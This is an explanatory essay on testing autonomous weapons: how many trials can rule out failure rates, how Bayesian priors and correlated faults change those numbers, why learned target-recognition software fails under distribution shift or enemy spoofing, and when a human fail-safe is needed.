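# Testing autonomous weapons: what it can show, and when a human fail-safe is needed

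## What does it mean to test an autonomous weapon, and what is a human fail-safe?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that can choose and attack a target without further action by the person who activated it. Before fielding such weapons, armed forces test them to find out whether they work and how often they go wrong. Any test programme that a military can afford will miss some faults. One remedy is a human fail-safe, a person kept at hand who can halt the weapon or change what it is doing when it fails or circumstances change.

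A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack, then dives on it. An operator might launch one over ten kilometres of road where scouts have reported enemy armour. Its camera picks up a vehicle, and its software gives the image a score of 0.94 for "tank". The munition dives because the score is above the 0.9 threshold set by its designers. If the vehicle is actually a friendly tank, or a tractor towing a length of pipe, this is a wrongful engagement, meaning an attack on something the operator did not intend to attack.

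### Three ways to run the same weapon

The munition could operate in three modes, which differ in what a person can do between the score and the dive. In semi-autonomous operation, it sends the picture back and keeps circling until the operator approves the attack. In supervised autonomous operation, it dives unless someone watching intervenes. In fully autonomous operation, it dives and nobody can intervene in time, perhaps because the enemy has jammed the radio link. Specialists often describe the human in these modes as "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop", respectively.

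*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs the US Department of Defense's own forces, defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs nothing more from its operator after activation to choose targets and attack them. The definition covers supervised weapons as well as fully autonomous ones. The directive's semi-autonomous class includes fire-and-forget homing missiles, which a pilot fires at a chosen target. The approval comes before launch, and nobody approves anything afterward.

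Whether a weapon counts as supervised depends as much on the time a person has to intervene as on the weapon's design. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre (2016) compares supervising such a weapon to supervising a self-driving car. A steering wheel and a brake help if the car moves slowly and the driver pays attention, but they give only the illusion of control if the car is at highway speed in dense traffic and the driver is looking elsewhere.

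### What learned software changes

Much of this automation is old. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both used to work on these questions at the Pentagon, trace its history in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026). During the Vietnam War, American forces began to use bombs that steered themselves onto bridges that people had chosen as targets. In the 1980s the Pentagon fielded the Patriot air-defence missile and the Close-In Weapon System, which protects ships. Both can detect and fire at an incoming threat faster than any human. Unlike the guided bombs, they can also choose the target, within a narrow class of things flying towards them. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that autonomy comes in degrees. They don't count software that recommends targets to a headquarters as an autonomous weapon, because people there decide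 what to do with the recommendations.

In a conventional automated weapon, programmers write the rules, such as which headings and speeds make an object count as a missile. A learned system gets part of its behaviour from training on data. Engineers collect labelled pictures, and an algorithm adjusts millions of internal numbers until the software's labels match theirs. Training is useful because nobody could describe a tank well enough to cover mud, netting and odd angles, but it makes the system harder to test. A tester can read a rule and work out where it will fail. Reading the numbers inside a trained network reveals far less, so most of what anyone knows about its behaviour comes from trying it out.

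South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile carries software trained on more than 800,000 image frames. The software lets the missile lock onto a fixed target in an emergency without the operator. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) calculate that the frames would fill less than ten hours of film, and they doubt that this is enough for a weapon that kills people. But running time seems a poor measure of the training data. The engineers probably chose the frames carefully, as they acknowledge, and a hundred hours of film of one tank on one range would be less useful for training. It would help a tester more to know which vehicles, backgrounds and weather the frames cover.

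The operating envelope is the set of conditions (place, weather, targets, enemy behaviour) for which designers built and tested the system. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test the system and what it encounters in use. For example, there is a distribution shift if every training picture shows a tank in summer and the system is then used in snow.

Learned software can also fail on inputs that no person would think to test. Scharre cites a 2015 experiment on neural networks, the kind of learned software most common in image recognition. The networks named objects about as well as people do, but when shown images that looked to people like static or wavy lines, they labelled them as animals or objects with more than 99.6% confidence. Those networks are old now, but a better average score doesn't solve the tester's problem, because the average doesn't show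 where the remaining errors are.

Horowitz and Kahn note in the Council on Foreign Relations article that software on board a weapon has to be narrow and well bounded. The weapons discussed here do not use chatbots. A large language model would require much more testing, and it is not yet clear how it would improve the weapon.

### What each kind of test is for

"Testing" in this field covers four activities: verification, validation, developmental testing and operational testing. The first two are defined by the question an engineer asks, and the last two by the occasion on which someone tries the weapon out.

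Verification checks that engineers built what the specification describes. If the specification requires the munition to ignore any vehicle that scores below 0.9, an engineer can inspect the code, or feed in pictures and see whether the munition follows the rule. Validation checks that the specification describes the right thing. The munition might pass verification and still be dangerous, because 0.9 was a bad threshold or because nobody thought about enemy tanks that its own side had captured and was driving back.

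Verification is less clear-cut for a learned component because no specification can list every feature that identifies a tank. The nearest substitute is a required score on a set of labelled pictures. An engineer can verify that score precisely, but how well it predicts performance on the road depends on how closely the pictures resemble conditions there, which validation has to check.

Developmental testing happens while engineers can still change the design. Testers check whether the weapon meets its technical requirements and look for ways it fails. They control the conditions, using known targets and an instrumented range and changing one variable at a time. In operational testing, which comes later, ordinary troops use the weapon against people playing a competent enemy, in conditions as close to war as safety and money allow. This tests whether such a unit can do its job with the weapon.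 The Department of Defense requires both kinds of testing, along with verification and validation, for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

Operational testing is also the natural place to measure the supervisor, who is part of the system, using two rates. The catch rate is the share of the machine's wrongful engagements that the supervisor stops in time. The false-stop rate is the share of its correct engagements that the supervisor wrongly stops. Both are needed because a supervisor who stops every engagement has a perfect catch rate but also keeps the weapon from ever firing.

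### Control, risk and damage potential

Scharre divides control of a machine that acts on its own into two parts. The operator must be able to predict what the system will do where they mean to use it, including the conditions under which it will fail, and must be able to correct it when it does something they did not predict. Testing helps with prediction and a human fail-safe makes correction possible, so the less the tests can establish, the more the operator must rely on the fail-safe.

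On this account, a failure is any loss of control in that sense. The cause might be a broken part, a bug, a change in the weather or an enemy who feeds the sensor false signals. Risk has two components, the probability of failure and its consequence. Scharre measures consequence by damage potential, the harm a failing system can do before someone corrects it or it stops by itself.

Damage potential depends on the hazard of the task. A weapon with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser, and one that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets radars. Damage potential also depends on the time between failure and correction, which the mode of operation largely determines. For weapons, Scharre adds the speed of engagements, how much ammunition the weapon carries and the area it can reach.

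He shows how much this matters by imagining the same fault in four weapons that attack radars. All four use the same seeker and software, and the software mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

- The HARM is an American missile that flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that the aircrew chose. The wrong object would have to lie inside the seeker's narrow view during that short flight, and after one bad shot the crew can stop firing.
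- The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. It too can hit only one wrong target, but it has far longer to find one, and the operator may be unable to recall those already in the air.
- A reusable drone with several missiles, which asks a person to approve each target, would search as widely as the Harpy. Its damage potential would still be close to the HARM's, because each approval covers one target and the controller can withhold the next.
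- The same drone without the approval step could attack one wrong target after another until it ran out of missiles, during a flight of 8 to 24 hours.

The software misreads a given object equally often in all four cases. The cases differ in how many chances it has to make that mistake and in whether anyone can intervene between attacks.

A flaw can do more harm when many copies of a weapon are in use. Identical weapons run identical software, so a flaw in one is likely to be in all of them. Because of this shared fault, every copy can fail under the same condition, possibly on the same day. Scharre therefore wants militaries to add up the damage potential of all the weapons of a type that are in use at once. He argues that people err in different ways, so thousands of soldiers are unlikely to make exactly the same mistake together. This may overstate the difference somewhat, since operators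 who took the same course and watch the same display can also share a blind spot, though it won't be identical in each of them, as a flaw is in copies of a program.

Scharre shows that an autonomous weapon has a higher damage potential than an otherwise identical semi-autonomous weapon. He acknowledges that this does not establish that the autonomous weapon is riskier overall, because it could be less likely to fail than a weapon under human control. He assumes throughout that the weapon performs properly under most conditions, and his concern is with the remaining conditions.

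### What the person is there to do

"Human control" can refer to several roles, and Scharre distinguishes three. As essential operator, a person does something the weapon needs in order to hit its target. As moral agent, a person judges whether the attack is justified, for instance whether destroying the target is worth the likely harm to civilians. As fail-safe, a person watches for failure or changed circumstances and can stop the attack.

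One American crew did all three within a few seconds. On 17 April 1999, during the air campaign over Kosovo, two F-15E fighters went to attack a mobile early-warning radar in Serbia. They carried the AGM-130, a weapon that the officer in the back seat flies by remote control, using an infrared camera in its nose. One crew launched it at coordinates supplied by the air operations centre, but still had not found the radar as the weapon closed in. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer called out that he was ditching the weapon and steered it into an empty field several hundred metres away. When they reviewed the tape after the flight, nobody could identify a radar on it, but the outline of a Serbian Orthodox church was unmistakable.

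The officer was the essential operator because the weapon needed him to steer it, the moral agent because he judged that whatever was there did not justify hitting a church, and the fail-safe because he broke off an attack already under way. Nothing in the story suggests that the weapon malfunctioned. It was heading where people had sent it, so a better test record would not have protected the church.

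This is a single case, and the conditions were favourable. Scharre took it from an article by Mike Pietrucha on why the next fighter should still have a crew. The officer had one weapon to watch, a live picture and a working link, and he was already paying attention because he was steering. Even so, he had about nine seconds between getting a clear picture and the last moment he could act on it.

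Automation can separate the three jobs. A satellite-guided bomb needs no steering, but if its crew can see the target area and send an abort signal, they remain moral agents and fail-safes. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds fired at bases, automatically tracks the incoming round, aims the gun and blocks off the airspace around friendly aircraft. A person then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that the sky is clear, and presses a button. Scharre thinks this is close to the best arrangement, because the automatic and human safeguards can each catch the other's mistakes. He also reports that at least 30 countries have similar defences with a supervised mode, for attacks too fast or too numerous for anyone to approve each shot.

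Scharre does not expect the fail-safe to prevent every error. The supervisor may discover that the weapon is failing only after it has hit something. But a supervisor who misses the first wrongful engagement entirely may still be worth having, because they can prevent further ones. This assumes that the supervisor is really checking. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can leave a human in the loop in name only. Scharre interprets the Patriot batteries' shooting down of friendly aircraft in 2003 as an example of this.

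### What is in service, and the choice it poses

In 2016 Scharre wrote that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", although he classed the Harpy as one. A decade later Wood and colleagues list the Harpy, the Brimstone anti-tank missile and the LRASM anti-ship missile among autonomous weapons already in use. They also report that Ukrainian firms offer modules that let a drone finish its attack after jamming cuts its link to the pilot. The Pentagon says its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, in a statement carried by NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026). But it acknowledges in its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, that future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The LRASM is American and can pick out one ship from a group, so the Pentagon's statement is consistent with Wood and colleagues'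 list only if picking out a ship does not count as selecting a target or as using AI.

Whatever the label, each of these weapons carries a residual risk, which is the risk that remains after design, testing and safeguards. The Department of Defense asks its engineers to reduce that risk to an acceptable level that still lets the mission succeed, since only a weapon that never fires would have zero risk. A person standing by to stop the weapon can lower the risk further, but this adds seconds of delay, relies on a radio link that the enemy can jam, and means that some correct attacks will be wrongly stopped. The military must therefore decide whether to have a person stand by or accept the risk that remains after testing.

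## How many tests would show that a weapon is reliable enough?

The risk that remains after testing depends on the number of trials and their results. Even if the weapon makes no wrongful engagements, which is the best possible result, a range of failure rates remains possible. A short calculation gives the top of that range.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose each trial of the loitering munition is one flight over a range where the testers have placed enemy tanks, friendly tanks and tractors. The trial fails if the munition dives on anything other than an enemy tank. If each flight has probability p of failure, regardless of earlier flights, the chance of no failure is 1 − p for one flight and (1 − p)^n for n flights.

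The tester wants a test so long that a weapon with failure rate p would rarely get through it. By convention, "rarely" means 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p. If the tester allows one failure, the tester needs more trials, because the weapon can pass with either no failures or one. The equation then becomes (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05.

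| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

At one live flight a day, the clean tests would take ten months, eight years and 82 years.

If a weapon passes, the tester can claim 95% confidence that its failure rate is below p. This means that a weapon with a failure rate of p or higher would fail the test at least 95% of the time. The probability that this weapon's failure rate is below p need not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely that was before the test.

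By this formula, a munition that completes 300 test flights without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 1%. If an army then used it in 5,000 engagements, about 50 could be wrongful. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 flights are too few to show that. To get the upper limit down to one wrongful engagement in 5,000, the army would need about 15,000 trials without a failure. For any number of planned engagements, keeping the upper limit to one wrongful engagement in total takes about three times as many failure-free trials.

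A test that allows no failures also rejects many good weapons. Suppose the standard is 1 failure in 100 flights and the weapon's true rate is 1 in 200. It would get through 299 flights without a failure only 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would have to be about 13 times better than the standard. A test plan should therefore allow some failures, and the tester has to set the number before the first flight. Suppose officials instead plan 299 flights, see one failure and only then extend the test to 473. A weapon that fails 1% of the time could then pass with no failures in the first 299 flights, or with one failure in those flights and none in the next 174. Its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%, and each further extension would raise it more.

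Only trials in which the failure could have happened count towards these totals. A flight over only enemy tanks cannot end in an attack on a friendly one, so it provides no evidence about that error.

### The same calculation for aircraft and cars

Civil aviation faced this problem with much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a system, such as flight-control software, that may fail on no more than one ten-hour flight in a billion. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours between failures. Testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

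Their calculation assumes that every input has the same probability of causing a failure and that the test takes place under real operating conditions. If that probability changes over time, the test has to be even longer. They also explain why software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out. Its faults are all there from the start, but the inputs that trigger them arrive by chance.

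Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that receives few inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. If the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it even to the one-in-a-billion target would take only 1.3 years. For a munition that makes a handful of attack decisions per flight, the exception would apply only to simulated trials, because a live flight can't be run in a tenth of a second.

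According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, an observer who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for t hours without a failure should give it a probability of t/(t + s) of running for another s hours without one. That makes it even odds that the system will last as long again. For the munition, 300 flights without a failure would give even odds that the next 300 would also be free of failures. The chance of getting through the next 5,000 engagements without a wrongful one would be 300/5,300, or about 6%.

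Despite these results, testing can still be useful at the failure rates that matter for weapons. Butler and Finelli accept that experiments can measure low reliability, which they define as anything worse than 1 failure in 1,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection against the enemy depends on sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple, conservative designs that protect against the system's own faults. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they object to readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit. The limit depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing someone will pay for. By that standard, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 looks affordable for a loitering munition, and ruling out 1 in 1,000 might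 be affordable for a cheap drone that survives its own trials. Ruling out 1 in 10,000 with live flights looks out of reach.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), RAND Corporation researchers Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Google's fleet, which had 55 cars in 2016, covered about 1.3 million miles from 2009 to 2015. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so showing that the cars match the human injury rate would take only 3.9 million miles without an injury.

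It takes far more driving to show that the machine is better than a person. If self-driving cars caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, they would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. By the same formula, if human gunners attacked the wrong thing in 1% of engagements and a munition did so in 0.8%, showing the difference would take about 12,400 trials, in which the munition would make about 99 wrongful attacks. Scharre's point that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than a person could well be true of some weapons, but proving a modest advantage would take thousands of trials. It would take even more if nobody knew the gunners' own rate precisely. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known and admit that this makes their totals too low.

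A car company can also keep collecting miles once its cars are in service, but a munition does not build up a comparable record in peacetime because it is not being used in combat.

The car calculation has critics. In a mailing-list exchange, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) is disappointed that the RAND paper mentions neither of the 1993 papers. In the same exchange, Phil Koopman calls the RAND paper dated and says that researchers have since explored the limits of such calculations at length. For weapons, the hardest assumption to defend seems to be that the result of one trial gives no information about the result of the next.

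### When 300 trials count as 30

Suppose there are 100 equally likely battlefield conditions, such as low sun on wet snow, or dust and burning vehicles. A software fault makes every copy of a munition attack the wrong target in one of these conditions, but the munition never errs in the other 99. Its average failure rate is 1%, the same as that of a munition that errs at random on one flight in 100.

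Suppose testers fly 300 trials, ten in each of 30 conditions chosen at random from 100. They will find the shared fault only if its condition is among the 30, so they will miss it 70% of the time. A munition that fails at random in 1% of flights would pass all 300 only 4.9% of the time. The shared fault is easier to miss because ten flights in the same condition all give the same result, so testers learn no more about it than they would from 30 flights in different conditions. Flying once in each of 95 conditions would cut the chance of missing it to 5%, with less than a third of the flights.

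The two munitions would also behave differently in war. Suppose an army launches 5,000 of one type, 100 in each of 50 battles, and each battle takes place in one of the 100 conditions. Either type would produce an average of 50 wrongful engagements. With random errors, there would be about one per battle. With the shared fault, there is a 60% chance that nothing goes wrong in any battle and a 40% chance that all 100 munitions attack the wrong thing in at least one. A commander could reasonably keep using the weapon while someone investigates a random error, but once a shared fault appears, the other munitions already in the air will fail too unless someone can stop them.

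*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) captures this difference with the probability that the next run fails given that the last one did, which it uses alongside the average failure rate. This probability is still 1% for random errors, but it is 100% for the shared fault as long as the next flight is in the same condition.

In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018), Sparrow, Tate and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, raise the same concern as Scharre about shared faults. They also doubt that testers can draw a proper sample of conditions, because nobody is likely to know how often each combination of surroundings, mission and internal state will occur, even without an enemy. The example above makes the tester's task easier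 by assuming a complete list of equally likely conditions. A real fault might need low sun, wet snow and a particular camera angle together, and testers might not have thought to list that combination.

A tester who understands how the software reaches its decisions can sometimes infer from the tested conditions how it will behave in similar ones. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) point out in *Trustworthy Autonomy* that a black-box system does not allow such inferences. Ten flights without a failure in low sun, for example, would then reveal little about how the system will perform in low sun with smoke.

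One possible remedy is to add a second classifier, built by a different team, and have the munition dive only when both agree. If each is wrong once in 100 flights and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together once in 10,000. But that independence is doubtful. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together much more often than independent errors would allow. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this happens partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A tractor towing a length of pipe, for example, would probably fool both classifiers. A second classifier would still probably help, but nobody could rely on the figure of 1 in 10,000 without flying about 30,000 trials, which the second classifier was meant to avoid.

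### What an update does to the record

A failure-free test record applies only to the version tested. If engineers correct a fault found in a trial, the corrected munition is a different weapon. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad correction can make a system. They see no way to gain confidence in the correction except to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

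This gives engineers a reason not to fix faults. Suppose the test plan allows one failure, and it happens on the 299th flight. The engineers need 174 more clean flights to reach 473 if they leave the software alone, but 299 new ones if they fix the fault. Responsible engineers would fix it anyway, but they might then be tempted to count the old flights as if the software had not changed.

Repeated fixing also has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with test data from a command-and-control system. After 40 failures, the system's total running time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. They report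 that such systems reach a stage where another fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

An engineer who changes hand-written rules may be able to confine the change to one part of the program and argue that the rest behaves as before. Retraining a neural network, however, can change millions of its numerical settings at once. A network retrained to recognise a tank under a new kind of netting may become worse at telling tanks from tractors, and only new trials would reveal this.

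Developers of self-driving cars often update their software during testing, so no single version accounts for the large total mileage they record. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) examines 51 months of such data from Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project.

### How far prior evidence helps

The figure of 299 leaves out what engineers know before the first flight from simulations, inspections and experience with earlier weapons. It would be odd to give this knowledge no weight, and Bayesian inference is the standard way to include it. An assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate. Together these probabilities are called the prior, and the assessor revises them according to how well each rate fits the test results. When failures are rare, the results reveal little about the failure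 rate, so the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. A prior chosen for mathematical convenience may make the conclusion more optimistic than the evidence supports.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, address this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they can defend, such as a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Many priors fit that statement. The method picks the one that gives the least support to the claim. After a clean record, the worst case is that all the good systems sit exactly at ε and all the bad ones sit at p, the rate that the tester wants to rule out. After n clean trials, the probability that the system is good enough is then

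θ(1 − ε)^n / (θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n).

For self-driving cars, they set the goal, ε, at a hundredth of the human fatality rate. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars meet this goal needs 69 million miles without a fatality, instead of 275 million. One who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

The same formula works for the munition. Suppose the goal is 1 wrongful engagement in 10,000, and the tests must rule out a rate of 1 in 100.

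| Confidence before testing that the munition meets the goal | Clean trials for 95% confidence that it is better than 1 in 100 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 76 |
| 80% | 157 |
| 50% | 296 |
| 10% | 517 |

The prior can greatly reduce the number of trials only if it is strong. With a prior of 50%, the assessor still needs almost all of the 299 trials that the classical method requires. An assessor who starts with a prior of 95% needs no trials, because that prior already assumes the conclusion.

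Zhao and colleagues suggest that 90% confidence might come from simple safety subsystems that contain no learned software, such as a monitor that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by established methods. A munition could have a hard-coded boundary that it may not cross. That could justify strong confidence that the munition won't attack anything outside it, but wouldn't prevent the munition from mistaking a friendly tank for an enemy one inside the boundary.

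A good track record is another possible source. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. An observer who began with no opinion should then give the next attempt a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, the developer would need to have built eight similar weapons, all known to have met the goal of 1 in 10,000. Showing this by testing would have taken about 30,000 trials without a failure for each weapon. For software that recognises targets, 90% therefore looks very hard to justify at present.

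An inflated prior leads the assessor to overstate confidence and run too few trials. For example, an assessor might claim a prior of 90%, fly 76 clean trials and declare 95% confidence. If the evidence justified a prior of only 50%, the correct confidence after those trials is 68%. If it justified 10%, the correct confidence is 19%. If the argument for 90% has an even chance of being worthless, the prior falls to 45% and the munition needs 317 clean trials, slightly more than the classical method, which ignores prior evidence, would require.

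The method also requires a lot of testing after a death. Zhao and colleagues find that supporting a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles takes 3.9 billion miles if there has been one death, even with the 90% prior. A uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, would require 1.15 billion. Once there has been a death, the worst case is that good systems have the lowest failure rate the assessor considers possible. A death in such a system would be extremely unlikely, so it is strong evidence that the car is not one of them.

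Doubts about an update also increase the amount of testing needed. Take a car whose old version has driven the required 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% confidence, it needs 19 million. At 80%, it needs 170 million, more than twice as many as the old version needed from scratch. It can need more because the assessor started with a strong belief that the old version met the engineering goal, but believes only that the new one is probably no worse than the old. By the same formula, a munition with 76 clean flights behind it would need 20 more after an update at 99% confidence, and 192 more at 80%.

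These calculations still treat the trials as independent. Salako and Zhao extend the conservative method to trials that may be correlated, and the example of the 100 conditions shows how much correlation can matter. Suppose the assessor thinks the munition is equally likely to have the shared fault or no fault at all. If the 300 clean flights were independent, they would lower the assessor's probability of a fault from 50% to about 5%. Because they covered only 30 conditions, they lower it only to 41%. More flights in those 30 conditions would not lower it further, so the testers would have to fly in some of the other 70.

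## Why can a weapon that passed its tests still fail in war?

A tester who flew the munition in all 100 conditions would still know little about how it behaves in a 101st. The calculation of how many trials are needed to rule out a failure rate is valid only if the trials resemble the weapon's later use. That resemblance is doubtful in war, where the landscape may be new, the enemy may have studied the weapon, and other machines may react to it. Sometimes the test record itself is doubtful because the testers could not tell a right decision from a wrong one.

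### When the background gives the answer away

An algorithm that learns from labelled pictures will use any feature that helps it tell the labels apart. If most of the pictures of one tank come from the same field, the grass predicts the label as well as the turret does. The algorithm will then score well on new pictures from that field and badly on pictures taken elsewhere.

Researchers have known for two decades that this happens with MSTAR, a standard collection of airborne radar images for testing software that recognises vehicles. It covers ten military vehicles, and recent networks name about 99% of its test images correctly. The images come from a flat grass scene, and *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) describes a "pseudo-correlation between target and background" there. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) removed the vehicle from every image by blanking out the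 middle, leaving a strip of ground 16 pixels wide around the edge. A network trained and tested on these strips still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Shaya then used the newer ATRNet-STAR collection, which has 40 types of civilian vehicle, to test how a change of scenery affects accuracy. Shaya trained the network on about 19,600 images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on about 77,800 images from a factory site, a town and woodland. The accuracy figures are averages over three runs, and guessing would give 2.5%.

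| What the network saw | Held-back images of the training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Only a square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Everything except that square | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Hiding the background slightly lowered the network's score on familiar scenes but raised it on new ones, so the background had been causing errors in new scenes. The gain was only 8 of the 74 points lost. Some of the remaining loss may still come from the background. The visible square was 80 pixels wide and the box around a typical vehicle only 45, so about two-thirds of the visible area was still ground.

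These numbers don't predict how often any weapon would fail, because the experiment is one researcher's preprint and telling 40 civilian vehicles apart is harder than telling a tank from a tractor. But other networks had already scored between 12.9% and 33.6% on the same new scenes, so the large fall isn't unique to Shaya's network. For a weapon tester, the 96.8% is the worrying figure, because a tester could not have predicted the fall from it. Shaya also warns that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. A tester who holds back random images for testing is therefore partly testing the network on near-copies of its training images.

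Training on more radar images did not help. Shaya repeated the experiment with SARATR-X, a network that had already been trained on about 180,000 of them. It matched the first network on the ordinary tests but scored 4 to 6 points higher when the vehicle was removed, so it was relying more on the background. Two networks with the same test score can evidently have learned different things. On the new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8%.

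A change of viewing angle has a similar effect. When Shaya trained networks on images taken from one angle above the ground, they scored 83% to 89% at that angle. Across all the combinations of training angles, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. When most vehicle types had training images at the test angle, accuracy at a 45-degree gap was 9.0% on the few types that did not, compared with 22.4% when no type had such images, because the network mislabeled most of those few as types it had been trained on at that angle. An army could easily have thousands of images of enemy tanks and only a handful of an ally's new troop carrier, in which case its software may tend to misidentify the carrier as a tank.

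Ordinary video has the same problem. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested a general-purpose image model, with no extra training, on 289 pictures of military vehicles cropped from three public videos from Ukraine. It scored 81%, 88% and 45% on the three videos, depending on video quality. A test on only the two clearer videos would have given a score above 80%.

Few researchers deliberately test for such failures. *SULAND v2* (2026), a paper on software that finds landmines from drones and ground robots, reports that only a few studies test detectors in new places, soils or light. *Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025) provides simulated aerial images in six kinds of weather, so a tester can train a network in one kind and test it in others, but not in weather that nobody thought to simulate.

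*Known Unknowns*, a report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), says that a battlefield will always vary more than the sample of data used to build and verify a system. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, which describes the report, gives an example from October 2020. An executive of a military sensor company demonstrated software for telling military vehicles from civilian ones, and in his video it marked a tree and a man walking through a car park as identical targets. If testing shows that a camera confuses trees with people, troops can watch for that error. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for people and this never came up in testing, troops may have no reason to doubt the machine until after the shooting.

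### An enemy who studies the weapon

Unlike snow, an enemy can deliberately target weaknesses in a weapon's software. The munition whose shared fault appears in one condition out of 100 has an average failure rate of 1% only if conditions occur at random. An enemy who discovers the fault will try to create that condition every time, and the failure rate then approaches 100% even though the weapon has not changed. Testers who sample conditions at random would probably never find a fault that appears in one condition in 10,000, but an enemy who finds it once can exploit it repeatedly.

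Scharre describes three ways to exploit a system. An enemy can hack it, feed it false data (spoofing), or take advantage of its predictable behaviour, which he calls behavioural hacking. The enemy can do this last one without breaking into anything, by arranging a situation in which the software's intended behaviour works to the enemy's advantage.

The published demonstrations come from civilian settings. Popular Science reports that researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign so that the 3 looked a little like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85 mph. Others stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and image-recognition software identified it as an iPod. Later software may well resist both tricks, but they show that a change too crude to fool a person can fool a system that does well on ordinary pictures. An ordinary test set would not have included the taped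 sign or the labelled apple.

The people who play the enemy in operational tests have only weeks and a limited budget, while a real enemy has the whole war, a strong motive and perhaps captured munitions to take apart. Scharre contrasts this with a nuclear power plant, where everybody is trying to keep the system safe. When an enemy changes tactics, the old test results also become less relevant, because they came from trials against an opponent who behaved differently. If engineers respond by changing the software, some of those results no longer apply to the new version either.

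### When nobody can say what the right decision was

Testers need an independent standard for judging whether the machine was right, which software engineers call an oracle. On the test range, they have a good one for checking whether the munition identified an object correctly, because they parked the tanks and tractors there themselves. It works much less well for judging whether the munition should attack the object at that moment.

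Suppose the munition finds an enemy tank beside a farmhouse with washing on the line, or a tank whose crew seems to be climbing out to surrender. Experienced officers might disagree about whether to attack, and the specification probably doesn't settle it. If 15 of 299 test flights end like this, the scorers can count them all as correct and report no failures, which supports a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. They can also count them all as wrong and report a failure rate of 5%. More flights would add more disputed cases without settling how to score them.

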